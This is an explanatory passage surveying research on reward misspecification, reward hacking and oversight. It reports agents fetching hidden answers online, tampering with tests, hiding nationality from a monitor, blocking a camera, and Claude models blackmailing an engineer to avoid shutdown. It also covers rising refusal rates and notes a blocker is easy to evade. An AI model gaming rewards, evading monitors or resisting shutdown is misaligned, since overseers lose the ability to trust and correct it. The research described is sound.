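Here V is the true reward that the robot would earn on average in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose Alice could have written one of two rewards. One keeps the robot on the path, which is worth 5 points to her. The other lets it cut across the grass, which is worth 6 points if she doesn't mind and 3 if she does. With β = 1, she would choose the first reward with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 0.88, if she minds about the grass, and e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶), or 0.27, if she doesn't. If the robot starts with even odds that she minds and sees that she chose the first reward, its probability that she minds rises to 0.88/(0.88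 + 0.27), or about 77%. None of these values depends on lava, so the robot's probability that lava is harmful doesn't change.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a route through the lava is worth 8 points if lava is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, while going around is worth 6. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of harm, the lava route averages 7 points, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities.

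"Inverse Reward Design" tested a robot that treats its specified reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and acts cautiously where that evidence is unclear. In simulated grid worlds, this worked substantially better than following the reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and had to rely on raw sensor readings. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings. The literal robot went to the places where the sensors disagreed, while the cautious one went to a target that both detected.

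The method depends on the stated reward producing the intended behaviour in training. One of its approximations treats whatever behaviour the reward produces in training as if Alice had demonstrated it. In CoastRunners, the score made the boat circle the lagoon during training, so the method would tend to infer that OpenAI wanted it to circle.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each training environment, so they don't have to find one that works everywhere. The method treats each reward as independent evidence of the true one. If Alice wrote three rewards like the one above, the robot would become 97% sure that she minds about grass. That would be too confident if she had copied the first reward twice.

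### Systems that stay uncertain

In an assistance game, a robot learns from everything a person does instead of from one written reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches the robot what the reward depends on.

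Uncertainty about what people want can also give a robot a reason to ask. Suppose a cleaning robot finds papers on the floor and estimates a 90% chance that they are rubbish. Throwing them away is worth 1 point if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner wants them, which averages −1.1. Leaving them is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.2 for the interruption, but the robot then discards only rubbish, for an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would have no reason to ask.

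Early methods for solving cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games became impractical as the number of possible rewards grew. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the simulated person chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching and achieved more for the person.

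### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to both methods is that the robot needs a model of how people express their goals, and this model can be wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy, because the policy determines how probable the action was under each goal.

Suppose the robot reaches for the papers and the owner stays silent. If the robot assumes that an owner who wanted the papers would object 95% of the time, the silence lowers its estimate of the probability that they are wanted from 10% to about 0.6%. Throwing them away is now worth about 0.88, more than asking, so the robot does it. But suppose the owner is in fact looking at a phone and would object only 20% of the time. The estimate should then have fallen only to about 8%, and asking would still have been better.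 Watching for longer would not help, because the robot would misread each further silence the same way.

Inverse reward design has the same weakness. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot knows the training environment, which rewards the designer could have chosen, and what behaviour each produces. If the robot wrongly believes that Alice tested it on lava, it treats the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe. If she tested it on gravel without recording this, the robot may avoid gravel unnecessarily.

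Malik and colleagues also relax the assumption that the person acts rationally. This removes one likely error, but designers still have to supply some account of how people behave. A robot could consider several accounts at once, but only ones somebody thought to include.

A robot that assists several people also has to allow for strategic behaviour. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), people first demonstrate what they like, and the robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. One person can gain by exaggerating. For example, a resident who mildly prefers a clean kitchen might clean only the kitchen so that the robot does the same. The resident has to live with the neglected rooms in the meantime, and Fickinger and colleagues study how far this discourages exaggeration.

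Uncertainty is still useful despite this objection, because a robot that sometimes asks will avoid some mistakes that a robot sure of its goal would make. But designers who could not write down what they want may find it just as hard to describe their own behavior.

### Better tests and judges

Developers of coding agents mostly work on the checks instead. Hidden tests stop an agent from writing special cases for inputs it can see, and running the tests elsewhere makes them harder to alter. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which gives agents a series of changes to make to the same project, does both of these. After each change, it runs the tests in a separate container, on a copy of the agent's files. Most of these tests also cover earlier work, so an agent generally cannot pass one step by breaking another. When the task is to make a program faster, the reward is

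reward = c × v

where c is 1 if the results are correct and v is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. Both are otherwise 0, so a fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing.

Hidden tests can still be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training tasks in which the tests require a spelling mistake in the output or the instructions refer to private discussions. The team built a judge that explores each project, runs commands and checks whether the instructions are clear and match the tests. It was better at judging clarity than at spotting mismatches. Training only on approved tasks improved results on two of three software benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

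The team also improved the grading of web pages. When judges looked at code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced these judges with one that watched recordings of a browser clicking buttons and filling in forms. Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.

### Closing known exploits

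Developers can also block a shortcut directly. Thaman's hardened environments, for example, greatly reduced cheating without making agents less successful. But the agents were not being trained in those environments, and training could have taught them new ways around the restrictions.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes agents that learned new ways to find the answers to their training tasks. The tasks came from real software repairs, and the team had removed both the later versions of each project, which contained the answers, and the links to its online copy. As the model became more capable, it learned to reconnect to the online copy or download the project's history again.

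The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. It could not cut off network access entirely, because agents need the network to install packages and read documentation.

The report plots training runs with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers, so a rising score cannot be taken as progress in programming. When the blocker was in place, performance on SWE-bench Verified still improved, and the average length of an attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

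The team read attempts from the run with the blocker and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating. This is weaker evidence than a count by independent reviewers would be. The rule also looks easy to evade, because it might not match a command that assembled the link from pieces.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a stricter defence against the same exploits, which disables Git commands, hides the project history and allows network connections only to approved services. These restrictions would be harder for an agent to evade, but they also block anything useful that nobody thought to approve.

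### Watching how the agent works

*The Verification Horizon* reports that after the Qwen team hardened its environments, attempts in which the agent tampered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% of attempts overall. This suggests that tampering no longer helped agents pass, although they may also have tampered more often on hard tasks. But attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, so training could still reinforce that behaviour.

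The team therefore added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original repair online, and reduced the reward when it found one. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent looked through recent attempts for new tricks and added them to the patterns the monitor checked for. The table shows average results on three benchmarks.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
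|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have chosen the worse training method. During the run without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while honest success fell sharply.

However, the monitor used in training also decided which passes were honest, so any trick it missed counted as an honest success. Training also gave the model a chance to learn which behaviour the monitor penalised. The large rise in passes that the monitor did not flag is encouraging, but separate reviewers would have to confirm how much of it is real.

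The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving their checks. Its results support this as practical advice, but the team goes too far in calling reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation. The theory of hackable proxies it cites shows only that hacking is possible.

### Finding hacks afterwards

A monitor is only useful if it can recognise cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests this ability with TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of coding sessions. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain 54 kinds of exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

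GPT-5.2, the best detector tested, had a macro F1 score of 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 combines how many cases a detector finds with how often its verdicts are right, averaged over hacked and honest transcripts, so it is not the share of hacks caught. For example, a detector that flagged 40 of 100 hacked transcripts and none of 100 honest ones would score about 67%, although it missed most of the hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar pattern on single transcripts, with no false alarms but many misses.

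Detectors were fairly good at catching agents that had altered tests, but much worse when recognising the exploit required understanding what the user wanted. They also tended not to flag a hack if the agent had openly described what it did, or if the user in the transcript had accepted the result, so a user who doesn't notice the cheating can cause the detector to miss it.

Deshpande and colleagues asked for subtle exploits, so detectors may do better on ordinary cheating, as the judge in *EvilGenie* did on clear cases. But cheating by real agents could also become harder to detect during training than these invented examples, because agents penalized only when a monitor catches them can still be rewarded for cheating it misses.

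### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Outcome feedback rewards only the final result, so a model whose two mistakes cancel out still earns full reward. Process feedback applies to each step, so it can penalise both mistakes. Uesato and colleagues used rewards for individual steps in 2022.

Rewarding steps is not enough if the agent still learns to maximise the total. It may take a useless step now because that makes later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are needed together to get the undeserved reward. Their remedy is to train the agent on one step at a time:

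value of an action = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be later. It replaces the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count, and it must not depend on what happens after the action.

A cleaning robot could cover its camera with a towel instead of sweeping, and ordinary training favours the towel because of the rewards that follow. MONA ignores those later rewards. Neither pulling down the towel nor starting to sweep earns an immediate reward, so the overseer's ratings decide what the robot learns to do. If the overseer gives 0.5 for sweeping and 0 for the towel, the robot sweeps. The overseer only needs to see no good reason for pulling down the towel, even without realising that it would fool the camera.

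Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same answer.
- **Loans.** A model decided on loan applications, and a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality, which affected the outcome. Ordinary training taught it to record nationality in a hidden form.
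- **Moving blocks.** An agent in a grid world earned reward when a camera saw it deliver a block. It learned to block the camera and then score twice.

MONA prevented these multi-step hacks without any way of detecting them. In the programming setting, the model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward than the one trained normally, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Multi-step hacking could return when the approval depended on outcomes.

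MONA limits an agent's performance, because the agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. AlphaGo's Move 37 baffled expert players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user, and the agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they thought those systems could do too little harm to justify the cost. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 weakens that judgement for current agents. But the two experiments that tested MONA with language models had only two steps each, and a coding agent may take more than a hundred. It is uncertain whether anyone could supply good approval for so many steps at a reasonable cost.

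### Teaching reasons

The methods described so far mainly concern what earns reward, but a model can also behave badly in situations that its training left out. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic studied scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the models' safety training, which consisted largely of conversations without tools.

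Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios very similar to the test scenarios. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions encouraging the assistant to discuss its values. Training on the best version of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, although the examples in both sets showed acceptable actions.

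The more important result came from training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Although these conversations looked quite different from the test scenarios, they produced the same improvement as the largest set of similar scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

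It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, and the misconduct rate was 19% without this step. The rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways besides adding reasons.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, but this doesn't show that it would survive training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

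### Training general traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good behaviour directly. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A grader scored each response against criteria for the trait. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, while a comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training.

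The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, with statistically significant improvements on 30 and significant declines on three.

A stricter test used only health conversations for the 5%, and this model also improved on unrelated tasks. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still leaves plenty of room for cheating. When the researchers kept the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement. The gains therefore came from what the grader rewarded, not simply from the new topics.

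Some of the improvement could reflect greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To address this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model recognised it was being evaluated.

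They also trained the model to give bad medical advice, to see whether its good behaviour would last. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not had reinforcement learning. Because only one of the models had reinforcement learning, the smaller drop doesn't show that the traits protected it. The experiment also didn't include a reward that keeps favouring cheating, which was enough to overcome the constitution that Khursheed and colleagues taught their small model.
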